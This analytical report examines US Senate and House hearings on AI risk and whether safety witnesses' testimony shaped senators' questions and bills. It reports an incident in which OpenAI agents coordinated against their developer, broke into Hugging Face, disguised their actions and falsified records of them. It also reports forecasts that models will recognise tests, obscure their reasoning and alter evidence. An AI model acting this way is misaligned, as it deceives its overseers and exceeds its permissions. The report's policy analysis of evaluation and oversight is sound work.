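On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, before the hearing, so Hobbhahn's testimony can't have prompted the promise, but the details are useful for judging his proposal. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a six-person Apollo team will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo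 can establish it independently. Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. A law could set a minimum level of access that a company couldn't negotiate down.

Hobbhahn also wanted to preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If a model plans to deceive someone, the plan may appear there. But when Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form people couldn't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they couldn't fully understand. Hobbhahn said other AI models might translate, but he called that "very brittle" and had no reliable technical solution, Liu reports.

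Congress could still forbid companies from making a model's reasoning less readable for the sake of performance. It would be much harder to write a rule guaranteeing that the readable text reflects everything that influences the model's answer.

His remaining requests were for monitoring and control measures that prevent harm, and for AI training to become a predictable engineering science, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Congress could legislate for monitoring fairly directly, but the second request is a research goal.

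### Automated AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, made the most direct argument about catastrophe. In his published speech, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. He said they planned to do this by automating AI research, and he gave them about a 50% chance of automating it by the end of 2028.

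He expected companies would then run swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would be like a board of directors for a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the AI to explain what it was doing. He feared that if those systems had the wrong goals and hid them, people might not notice until it was too late.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why such problems would become harder to detect:

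- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will say less about how they behave elsewhere.
- Researchers are losing the ability to follow a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought.
- Models are becoming better than people at hacking, and may be able to alter the evidence of what they have done.

The July incident supports parts of this argument. The agents tried to disguise their actions, and METR found false records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though it judged the falsification to be small in scale. Kokotajlo added that the models involved had apparently done reasonably well in earlier tests of whether they followed their developers' intentions. But reviewers could still reconstruct much of what happened. Predicting a lasting loss of human control from this incident requires assuming that concealment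 will improve faster than detection. It may well, but a single incident can't establish that trend.

He described the swarm as "about a thousand strong", which falls between Painter's figures for the message board and the attack.

If Kokotajlo is right that tests will soon provide "almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations, Hobbhahn's evaluators can't depend on tests alone. Apollo's plan for OpenAI partly addresses this, because its team will also check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether any models have tried to do so during internal use.

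Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency. LaCasse lists the disclosures Kokotajlo would require: incident logs, the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and information that helps outsiders measure and predict how fast AI is improving. Kokotajlo also wanted companies to use less of their computing power to automate AI research. Estimates he cited suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development. As an example, he suggested lowering that share to 10% and using the freed computing power for safety research, helpful products and lower prices.

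This was the only proposal at the hearing designed mainly to slow AI development. But regulators would have to decide what counts as AI research, and a company could try to relabel an experiment as safety work or product development. Kokotajlo proposed checking compliance by whether progress towards automated research visibly slowed. That would help, but progress might also slow because a technique had stopped working, or continue because researchers had found ways to use less computing power.

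Republicans and Democrats on the panel worried that China wouldn't slow down too. Kokotajlo argued that slower American progress would also slow China's, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models. If so, his proposal would shrink the US lead less than senators feared. The more Chinese companies rely on American work, the smaller the loss would be. Toner testified in April at a hearing on a closely related subject.

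### Who should pay for the damage

Paul Ohm of Georgetown University gave the most detailed legal advice, though he wasn't a safety-affiliated witness. He said that victims may already be able to sue under state laws on negligence and faulty products, and that federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices might also apply. Criminal law is harder to use because many offences require proof of intent, and an AI agent can break into a computer without anyone at the company intending it.

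Ohm therefore recommended strict liability for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the company was careless, so his proposal is tougher than Hawley's planned bill on reckless design. A victim suing over recklessness would need to know what the company's engineers had understood about the risks, and METR's six days at OpenAI show how hard that is to find out.

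Strict liability of this kind probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the break-in doesn't seem to have injured anyone or damaged critical infrastructure. Ohm's other proposal fits the attack better. He suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that people could sue AI developers and deployers for losses when an agent carries out a cyberattack.

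A lawsuit may test existing law first. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing. The group wants a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos was more concerned with attackers who use AI as a tool. He told senators that AI makes attacks on industrial equipment faster and easier, though it doesn't necessarily produce new kinds of attack. In his example, an attacker used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. He wanted better laws on sharing information about attacks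 and a clearer federal contact for operators under attack.

### The recommendations of 2026 and their predecessors

The table compares the main proposals from September 2026 with those from the three Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024. It also includes Morgan Plummer, who testified to the House on 2 December. A dash means the proposal wasn't among the main ones at the earlier hearings.

| Recommendation | Witnesses in 2026 | Closest proposal in 2023–24 |
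|---|---|---|
| Public reporting of incidents | Painter, Kokotajlo | Compulsory incident reporting (Amodei, Bengio, Russell) |
| Publishing more about capabilities and safeguards | Painter | Sharing of test results (Saunders) |
| Independent evaluation during development | Hobbhahn | Independent audits (Altman, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio, Russell) |
| Compulsory tests before release | Plummer | The same (Altman, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio, Russell, Saunders) |
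| Monitoring and control of models in training and use | Hobbhahn | Compulsory shutdown mechanism (Russell, Amodei) |
| Readable model reasoning | Hobbhahn | – |
| Disclosure of how companies use their computing power | Kokotajlo | – |
| Less computing power for automating AI research | Kokotajlo | – |
| Strict liability for severe harm | Ohm | Liability in general (Altman, Bengio) |
| Right to sue over attacks by AI agents | Ohm | – |
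| National privacy law | Ohm | – |
| Better sharing of information about cyberattacks | Gaudette | – |

Licences and a new federal agency were main proposals in 2023 but not in 2026. The later witnesses concentrated on letting outsiders see what companies are doing and on making companies pay for damage. They may have thought a licensing system had little chance because the White House opposed most regulation, or they may have concluded that companies' behaviour during development mattered more than permission to release a model.

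More surprisingly, none of the main proposals in September 2026 was a recall rule like the one Stuart Russell had proposed. His rule would have covered OpenAI's agents, and Hawley compared the breakout to failures that lead to recalls in other industries.

### Stronger evidence, but still forecasts

The safety witnesses of 2023 and 2024 had no comparable incident to describe. Painter could give senators counts of agents and messages from a published review. Outsiders could check only part of his evidence because OpenAI controlled access to the underlying records, but they could check more of it than of Amodei's confidential study on biological weapons.

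The incident also showed that agents can work together against their developer's wishes, which senators could reasonably have called purely hypothetical in 2023. It didn't show that such agents would be capable enough and hard enough to catch to cause a catastrophe. To argue that, Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn had to predict what later systems would do. Hobbhahn said companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, about the same period as Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo's forecast has a clear deadline, but a 50% chance is compatible with either result, so judging his accuracy would take many such forecasts.

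Misuse was Amodei's main concern in 2023, and a federal agency has since tested chatbots for it. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours, all four had given information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test had used an older version of ChatGPT. Like the student exercise cited in 2023, the test doesn't prove that a beginner could carry out the plan. Hassan says one of the Homeland Security committee's first hearings in the new Congress will deal with the risk AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure.

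## Whether testimony changed members' later questions

Some senators repeated what safety-affiliated witnesses had told them. In the clearest case, Richard Blumenthal adopted Dario Amodei's forecast about biological weapons, but he did so at the July 2023 hearing where Amodei testified, and he left the subject out of his opening statement seven weeks later. The evidence that testimony influenced members is weaker for licences and whistleblower protection, because each idea had reached Congress before a safety witness testified about it. Other senators at the July hearing mostly asked about elections, privacy, workers and the power of large companies.

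### Four tests of influence

A member's statement is better evidence of a witness's influence if it passes these tests:

- Timing: the testimony came before the statement.
- Wording: the statement contains something specific to the testimony, such as an unusual number, example or mistake.
- Credit: the member names the witness or the hearing as the source.
- Alternatives: no earlier or separate source explains the statement equally well.

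Passing the timing test is only weak evidence that testimony changed a member's questions, because almost anything a member says about AI comes after some hearing on it. Failing the test nearly rules out that explanation. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a "hoop test", since a theory has to jump through it to survive but gains little support by doing so.

A member's later question is more likely to have come from testimony if it repeats the witness's wording. A shared mistake is especially strong evidence because two people seldom make the same one independently, but a stock word like "guardrails" is almost no evidence. A member who credits a witness knew about the testimony, but members also thank witnesses out of politeness or cite an expert for a view they already held. The hardest step is ruling out other sources for the question, because private meetings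 leave few records.

One way to combine the tests is to ask how much likelier each piece of evidence, $E$, would be if the testimony had influenced the member, $I$:

$$\frac{P(I \mid E)}{P(\text{not } I \mid E)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid I)}{P(E \mid \text{not } I)}$$

As an illustration, if the chance of influence starts at 20% and 70% of similar statements would have come after the testimony even without influence, passing the timing test raises the chance only to about 26%. If the statement also contains a phrase that is six times as likely to appear when the testimony influenced the member, the chance rises to about 68%. Crediting the witness would raise it further, but by less than simple multiplication implies, because a senator reading from a staff memo may take both the phrase and the witness's name from it. A statement that passes all four tests is strong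 evidence of influence, though the member might still have reached the same view without the hearing.

### What political scientists have found

In *Interest Organizations, Information, and Policy Innovation in the U.S. Congress* (2007), Burstein and Hirsh studied whether the content of testimony affects what Congress enacts. They analysed testimony at hearings on a sample of policy proposals, and distinguished between information about how important a problem was, whether the proposed solution would work, and how the issue might affect members' re-election. Information about whether a proposal would work seemed to affect its chances of enactment.

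That doesn't prove testimony changed votes, since a proposal with good prospects may attract better-prepared witnesses. But it suggests a weakness in the safety witnesses' case in 2023. They spent much of their time on how serious the danger was, and had less evidence that licences or tests would reduce it. Yoshua Bengio gave a figure for how much regulation would help, but didn't explain the figure.

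Members may also have no interest in learning from a witness. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park, who worked with Ban and You on the witness data, studied when members grandstand, meaning they use a hearing to send a political message rather than to gather information. She had people rate a sample of members' statements from House hearings held from 1997 to 2016, then trained a computer model to score the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had less power over legislation, for example when the other party controlled both Congress and the White House. In a later paper, *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), she found that members who grandstanded more went on to win a larger share of the vote.

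On this evidence, a committee chair with a bill to write is more likely than a powerless member to ask questions in order to learn. Testimony would therefore have been more likely to influence Blumenthal in 2023 than a member with less power, although Park's data are from the House and Blumenthal sits in the Senate.

Some House members also admit they need help. At a hearing on cybersecurity and emerging technology, Josh Brecheen, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee, called the subject "such an exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts", according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

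### Biological weapons within a few years

Blumenthal opened the July 2023 hearing by saying that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers about two years away. He added that it might be less, because of the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms. Amodei had used the same three inputs in his written statement, and Blumenthal said he had read all three witnesses' statements.

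The remark therefore meets the tests of timing and wording, and nearly meets the test of credit. It is less clear whether it meets the test of alternatives, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows that Blumenthal had also talked to Amodei separately about how Anthropic tested its model for biological dangers. Amodei very probably influenced him, but it's impossible to say how much of that influence came from the testimony.

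Blumenthal based one of his most detailed questions on the same conversation. He contrasted Anthropic's use of biosecurity experts with another company's apparent use of graduate students, and asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but thought it mattered more that the rules could change as people learned which tests worked.

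When Blumenthal endorsed the forecast, he also left out its conditions, which made it sound more certain than it was. Only Amodei had given a date for biological weapons. Later in the hearing, Blumenthal said all the witnesses seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but Bengio replied that it might take a couple of decades.

Seven weeks later, in his opening statement at the hearing on 12 September, Blumenthal listed breaches of privacy, civil rights violations, deepfakes and impersonation among the harms for which companies should be liable. He didn't mention biology. He recalled asking Sam Altman in May what his greatest fear was, and giving mass unemployment as his own.

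The strongest evidence that testimony changed members' later questions involves Amodei. He ran a company that Congress might regulate, so his case is limited evidence that independent safety researchers had influence.

### Licences for frontier models

Blumenthal endorsed licences at the July hearing before any witness spoke, saying he was building on the previous hearing, where Altman and Gary Marcus had both proposed them. His first suggested rule was "establishing a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he used the same words at the September hearing to introduce the first item in the framework he had written with Josh Hawley.

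Bengio and Russell had supported licences between those two statements, but this did not affect the wording. They may have made Blumenthal more confident or helped persuade his colleagues. Still, the simplest explanation is that he settled on licences after the May hearing and continued to support them.

In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported licensing. He told the subcommittee that licences were "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and compared them to a driving licence. Blumenthal said that talking to industry leaders like Smith had encouraged him. William Dally of Nvidia dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction but accepted that high-risk sectors could need stricter licensing.

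The case for the safety witnesses' influence is slightly stronger on shutdown mechanisms. In July Blumenthal credited Russell with recommending that operators must be able to terminate an AI system, and asked whether a law should require it. But in the same question he noted that Microsoft had proposed something similar, called "safety brakes". Smith argued for these himself in September, for AI that controls systems such as the electricity grid. By then a senator could have picked up the idea from either Russell or Smith.

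### Protection for whistleblowers

William Saunders asked Congress to protect whistleblowers in September 2024, but the issue had already reached the Senate. In June he and other current and former employees of AI companies had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 1 August, nearly seven weeks before Saunders testified, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about claims that OpenAI's staff agreements discouraged employees from reporting concerns to the authorities. Grassley was on the full Judiciary Committee but not on Blumenthal's subcommittee.

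Saunders may still have influenced Grassley through the open letter, but that influence would have come from the letter and its press coverage before the hearing. The idea of protecting whistleblowers is also too common for its source to be identified from wording alone. Better evidence would be a later question that used a detail from Saunders's account of security at OpenAI, or a senator who said the hearing had changed his or her mind.

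The table applies the tests to the statement or action most relevant to each claim.

| Test | Biological weapons: Blumenthal, July 2023 | Licences: Blumenthal, September 2023 | Whistleblowers: Grassley, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Passes, because he had read the written statements | Passes, but he had backed licences before the July witnesses spoke | Fails |
| Wording | Passes: the date and the three inputs match | Fails: the same words as before the July testimony | Too general to help |
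| Credit | Mostly passes, though he credited several witnesses with Amodei's date | He had earlier credited the May hearing | Doesn't apply |
| Alternatives | Uncertain, because of the private conversation | Fails: OpenAI and Microsoft also wanted licences | Fails: the open letter came first |

### Members who attended and members who didn't

Thirteen senators attended at least part of the May 2023 hearing with Altman. Five of the subcommittee's eleven members came to hear Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July, and seven came in September. The low turnout in July isn't good evidence of low interest, because many senators were flying back to Washington that day. Blumenthal had landed less than an hour before the hearing.

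Questions for the record show a similar difference. The printed records include written answers from witnesses at the May and September hearings but none from the July hearing, although Blumenthal had kept that record open for two weeks. Senators may have had fewer questions for the safety witnesses, or less time in the last week of July.

Of the five senators at the July hearing, Jon Ossoff asked nothing and only Blumenthal pursued the biological risk. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political adverts and scammers who imitate a relative's voice, and she asked about both again in September. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' pay. She also asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no.

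Hawley quoted Amodei's recommendation to secure the AI supply chain, then asked whether the United States should restrict components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong hands. Hawley nevertheless concluded that the country needed "strategic decoupling" from China. His use of the testimony passes the tests of wording and credit, although Amodei had not endorsed his conclusion.

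Hawley's views on catastrophic risk appear to have changed. In July 2023 he said "the true nightmare" was a few corporations gaining control of AI. His September 2026 letter to Altman, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), discussed existential risk and noted that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hawley had heard Bengio and Russell testify three years earlier, but in the passage on existential risk he cited experts' recent public warnings instead.

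Members who weren't at the July hearing also raised the biological risk. Jay Obernolte, a House Republican, did so in April 2025 at a hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, he cited an evaluation in which DeepSeek's model was the worst of those tested at blocking information about biological weapons. The transcript garbles the evaluator's name, which was apparently Anthropic. Obernolte concluded that the United States should lead in AI and regulate it with a light touch, whereas Amodei had wanted compulsory tests before release.

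Maria Cantwell, who isn't on the Judiciary Committee, came closer to Amodei's position in July 2026. She wanted the federal government to lead testing of frontier models with help from specialists in biodefence, cybersecurity and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. But she also recalled working on the government's role in AI about six years earlier, long before Amodei testified, according to the committee's *Telecom Subcommittee Hearing* (2026).

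Attendance is a poor measure of exposure because absent members can read a transcript or get a summary from staff. Members who attend may also do so because they already care about the issue. A better study would measure how attending senators' questions changed after a hearing and compare that with the change among senators who missed it for unrelated reasons, such as a late flight. With only eleven members on the subcommittee, the study would need to cover many hearings to detect an effect.

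### Did senators adopt the industry's view?

Leach argues that senators in the "Oversight of AI" series took up the technology industry's way of thinking. She worked through about 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings. After classifying the witnesses, she grouped passages of one to six lines into broad themes and wrote memos on the beliefs about AI that participants seemed to share. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators accepted:

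- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies' success in AI serves the country's values and interests.

Leach's best evidence concerns claims about AI's benefits. Altman told senators in May that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems couldn't do so yet. In July Blumenthal included the same two examples among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. The timing and wording are consistent with Altman's influence, although both examples are common in speeches about technology. Leach also points out that belief in large benefits wasn't confined to industry. Russell told senators that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and didn't explain the figure at the hearing.

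In two of her other examples, the senator spoke before the industry witnesses she quotes. She quotes Dally saying that the AI genie is "already out of the bottle", then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke in May and Dally in September. She also presents Senator Chris Coons as taking up the industry's argument about China, but Coons spoke in May too, before the industry witnesses she quotes on rivalry with other countries. The examples show that senators and companies shared these beliefs, but not that the companies supplied them.

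The study's design also made safety witnesses' influence hard to find. Leach looked mainly for beliefs that rested on ideas of technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, so a senator who repeated Bengio's warning about loss of control wouldn't fit any of her three themes. She was the only coder and did not report checking whether a second person would group the passages the same way. She gave representative quotations but did not count how many senators expressed each belief. All six hearings came from one subcommittee in one Congress, with the same chair.

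*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the July hearing as "focusing a surprising amount on AI X-risk", meaning existential risk. The writer had expected to collect only a handful of quotations but found plenty. Because the writer was looking for safety themes and Leach was looking for industry's influence, neither selection shows what a typical senator took from the hearing.

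When Dally, an industry witness, called uncontrollable AI science fiction, Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true". This is one of the few later questions in which a senator used a safety concern to challenge a company's claim. But he added that the fear was real in people's minds whether or not it was "fact-based", so his question was partly about public confidence.

Leach's account fits Hawley less well. In July he said he had no interest in the corporations' profits, and he spent much of his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic. Her account fits policy better, because OpenAI and Microsoft also supported licences, which headed Blumenthal's list in both July and September. *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Blumenthal's office, quotes him as saying that "Top industry executives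 and leading experts will help us shape legislation". Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor on the September panel, urged senators to resist the idea that AI is inevitable and to ask whether some systems should exist at all. Blumenthal said he took Hartzog's warning against half measures to heart, then asked whether the licensing plan would be enough.

### Blumenthal and the pause

In July, Blumenthal said of the pause in AI development that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach uses this remark as her main example of a senator treating AI as inevitable. He also compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that he wouldn't consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power.

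The context supports only part of that conclusion. Blumenthal was replying to Hawley, who had been talking about badly paid workers in Kenya, and then turned immediately to training American workers. He predicted that a pause wouldn't happen, but didn't discuss whether it would be a good idea. He also used his gold-rush comparison to argue for rules, and at the same hearing he supported licences and a new agency, which could slow companies down.

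None of the three witnesses had asked the subcommittee for a pause, although Bengio and Russell had signed the open letter calling for one. Blumenthal accepted the witnesses' account of the danger and several of their remedies, but rejected the more drastic step of a pause. Leach is right, though, that Blumenthal gave no reason for ruling one out beyond the pace of the race. If AI was as dangerous and as close as Blumenthal had just said, the idea deserved a fuller answer.

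### China and the September 2026 hearing

Members of both parties raised a similar objection to slowing down after hearing about OpenAI's agents on 30 September 2026. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Chamber of Progress had found China to be mainly a Republican concern in 2023, but Peters shared it.

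It was a reasonable reply to Daniel Kokotajlo, who wanted companies to use much less computing power for automating AI research, but a weaker one to Chris Painter and Marius Hobbhahn, who mainly asked for published information and independent evaluators. Those measures might cause some delay, but a company can report a break-in, for example, without stopping its research.

Some members did respond to these narrower requests. Roll Call reports that Ashley Moody, a Republican, asked about transparency and how to legislate for incident reporting. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the panel, worried that nobody knew how many incidents went unreported. Both subjects closely match Painter's testimony, but same-day questions can't show a lasting effect, and Blumenthal had already suggested mandatory incident reporting in 2023. Hawley's liability bill can't have come from the witnesses' testimony,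 because he announced it the day before they spoke.

Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, challenged the argument about China. According to Liu, he asked why a country that had "severely restricted the internet and social media" would let rogue AI agents operate freely in its tightly controlled economy.

Gallego's point works best as a reply to the claim that safety rules would bind only American companies. A government that fears losing control has its own reasons to restrict agents that ignore instructions, so China might accept some of the same limits. But China could keep such agents off its public networks and still build more capable ones in secure laboratories, which was closer to Peters's concern.

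## Whether testimony reached reports and bills

Several proposals from safety-affiliated witnesses reappear in Senate frameworks and bills, but companies had usually proposed the same things. The closest matches are single clauses in two Senate bills, one on testing the most powerful AI systems and one on protecting whistleblowers. Neither bill seems to have got out of committee. Josh Hawley's liability bill is more closely linked to a hearing with safety witnesses than any other bill, but he had announced its main terms before they testified.

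### Four policy documents

Blumenthal and Hawley published their one-page framework on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified in July. It names no witness. It called for licences, registration of the most capable models, tests before release, audits and incident reporting. Altman and Marcus had asked for licences, tests and audits in May, so registration is better evidence of the July witnesses' influence. The framework also called for companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI model. Russell had recommended that, but Christina Montgomery of IBM had made a similar point in May.

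The framework used Microsoft's phrase, "safety brakes," for shutting systems down and asked for them in high-risk uses, whereas Russell's rule would have covered every AI system. A 2025 press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, describes the framework as a set of guardrails to protect consumers, with no mention of catastrophe.

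In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a letter on extreme AI risks to Schumer's working group. The letter covered only the danger that AI would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The senators proposed licences for releasing the largest models, and suggested that a coordinating body, an existing agency or a new agency could handle the licensing. Amodei had also asked senators to concentrate on dangers of this kind, but the senators' staff could have relied on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered the same dangers and used the same threshold for large models. The letter left out loss of control, which was Bengio's main subject.

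The working group of Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published its roadmap in May 2024. It drew on Schumer's private AI Insight Forums, which gave safety researchers a more direct way to influence it than testimony. According to Scripps News, the group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little to follow up. The roadmap left three questions that safety witnesses had raised to committees: how likely artificial general intelligence was, how great its risks would be, and when models should need testing before release. Toner and Saunders testified four months after the roadmap was published, so their testimony can't have influenced it.

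The House task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, reported in December 2024. It made nearly 90 recommendations and generally preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, much as IBM had suggested. It found little evidence for restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei and Bengio had wanted limits on the open release of dangerous models. The task force may have considered their argument and disagreed with it, so the lack of a matching recommendation doesn't prove that it ignored them.

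### Why committee reports are scarce

The report that accompanies an approved bill is a natural place for a committee to explain which testimony persuaded it. But most bills to regulate AI have never had a committee vote, according to Mother Jones. A Senate committee can also approve a bill without writing a report.

One AI bill about children did win a committee vote. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, announces that the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots encourage minors to harm themselves. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. Bereaved parents had also testified at a hearing Hawley chaired in September 2025, about six weeks before he introduced the bill. No proposal from a safety-affiliated witness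 has moved as directly from testimony to a committee vote.

The House Science Committee approved a larger group of AI bills in July 2026. Saxena (2026) counts eleven in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, while Mondaq's *AI* (2026) counts ten. Ten is probably right, because Saxena also writes that the sponsors had split one draft into eleven bills, and one of those went to a different committee. The bills cover subjects such as research access, cybersecurity, the workforce and energy standards for data centres. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

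The eleventh was the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for the most powerful models. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November. Because the sponsors had divided the draft, the part closest to the safety witnesses' concerns was left without a committee vote, and so without a committee report.

The annual defence bills are the most likely exception. The committees' reports on them contain instructions on a wide range of subjects. The defence law for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including artificial general intelligence. Mark Beall, whose AI Policy Network wants the government to prepare for such systems, testified in June 2025, while Congress was still working on the bill. But the Pentagon routinely plans for new technology, so the idea could easily have arisen without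 testimony.

The fiscal 2027 bill may include tighter controls on exports of AI chips. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated language from four bills, one of which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. In 2023, Amodei had asked senators to secure the supply chain, but the more immediate cause of the renewed push in November 2026 was a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China.

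### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for any AI system whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the adjustable settings that training produces). Anyone who released a system without complying, or otherwise broke these rules, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

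The table compares the main clauses with testimony from the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024.

| Clause | Closest testimony | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Covers systems above a computing threshold | Bengio's register of large models; Altman called computing the easiest measure | Same approach, but the number has another source |
| Compulsory participation in government testing before release | Tests before release (Altman, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio, Russell, Saunders) | General |
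| Testers with expertise "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors" | Blumenthal's exchange with Amodei about testers' qualifications | Close |
| Independent assessments "to the extent feasible" | Independent audits (Altman, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio, Russell) | Weaker than the witnesses wanted |
| Data on the likelihood of loss of control and "scheming behavior" | Bengio's warning about AI that resists being turned off | Same subject |
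| A later plan covering licences and perhaps a new agency | Altman, Marcus, Bengio, Russell | Postpones what they asked for |
| Energy Department in charge | Amodei wanted NIST; Altman, Marcus and Russell wanted a new agency | None |

The clause on testers' expertise matches the testimony best. Blumenthal asked Amodei at the hearing whether a law should set qualifications for testers, and two years later he co-sponsored a bill with a similar standard. But he had raised the subject himself after a private talk with Amodei, so the clause is better evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill than that the hearing did.

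The bill never mentions biology. Its reference to "weaponization" by foreign adversaries and terrorists would include biological weapons, but the bill contains nothing specific from the forecast that Blumenthal endorsed at the July hearing. That endorsement was the clearest case of a witness influencing a senator's words, but the forecast apparently didn't lead to a clause in his bill.

The $10^{26}$ figure was already in Biden's executive order and in the Romney letter. California's AI law also uses it, and Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) gives it as 100 septillion operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law. That would make it hard to update the definition as developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

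The bill defines scheming much as Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research does, as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators. Hobbhahn testified a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, so any influence he had on it must have come through published research or private contact.

The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended", such as a customer-service chatbot that gives legal advice against its maker's wishes. Russell's list of unacceptable acts was much narrower, with examples like self-copying and breaking into other computers. The drafters would probably have produced something closer to that list if they had worked from his testimony. The bill mentions self-replication only in its instructions for the Energy Department's later plan.

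The bill also lacks Russell's two most distinctive rules, compulsory withdrawal of unsafe systems and a compulsory shutdown mechanism. It wouldn't require developers to report incidents either. It defines "adverse AI incident" at length, but for the testing programme, which would estimate how likely such incidents are.

A system also wouldn't have to pass the tests, so a developer could take part, supply everything the department asked for, receive a worrying report and still release the system. Bengio had wanted bans on systems that developers couldn't show to be safe, and Marcus had wanted developers to prove that benefits outweighed harms. The ban on release also wouldn't cover a system that a company used only internally, as OpenAI did with the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. The duty to take part in testing could cover such a system, though, because that duty can apply from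 the start of training.

Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements and perhaps a new agency. Licensing had been the first item in the 2023 framework, so by leaving it to a later plan the sponsors moved away from a proposal that both safety witnesses and OpenAI had supported. They may have thought it couldn't pass a Republican Congress. They went further than the witnesses by having the programme draw up options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", which wasn't a main proposal at any of the three Senate hearings.

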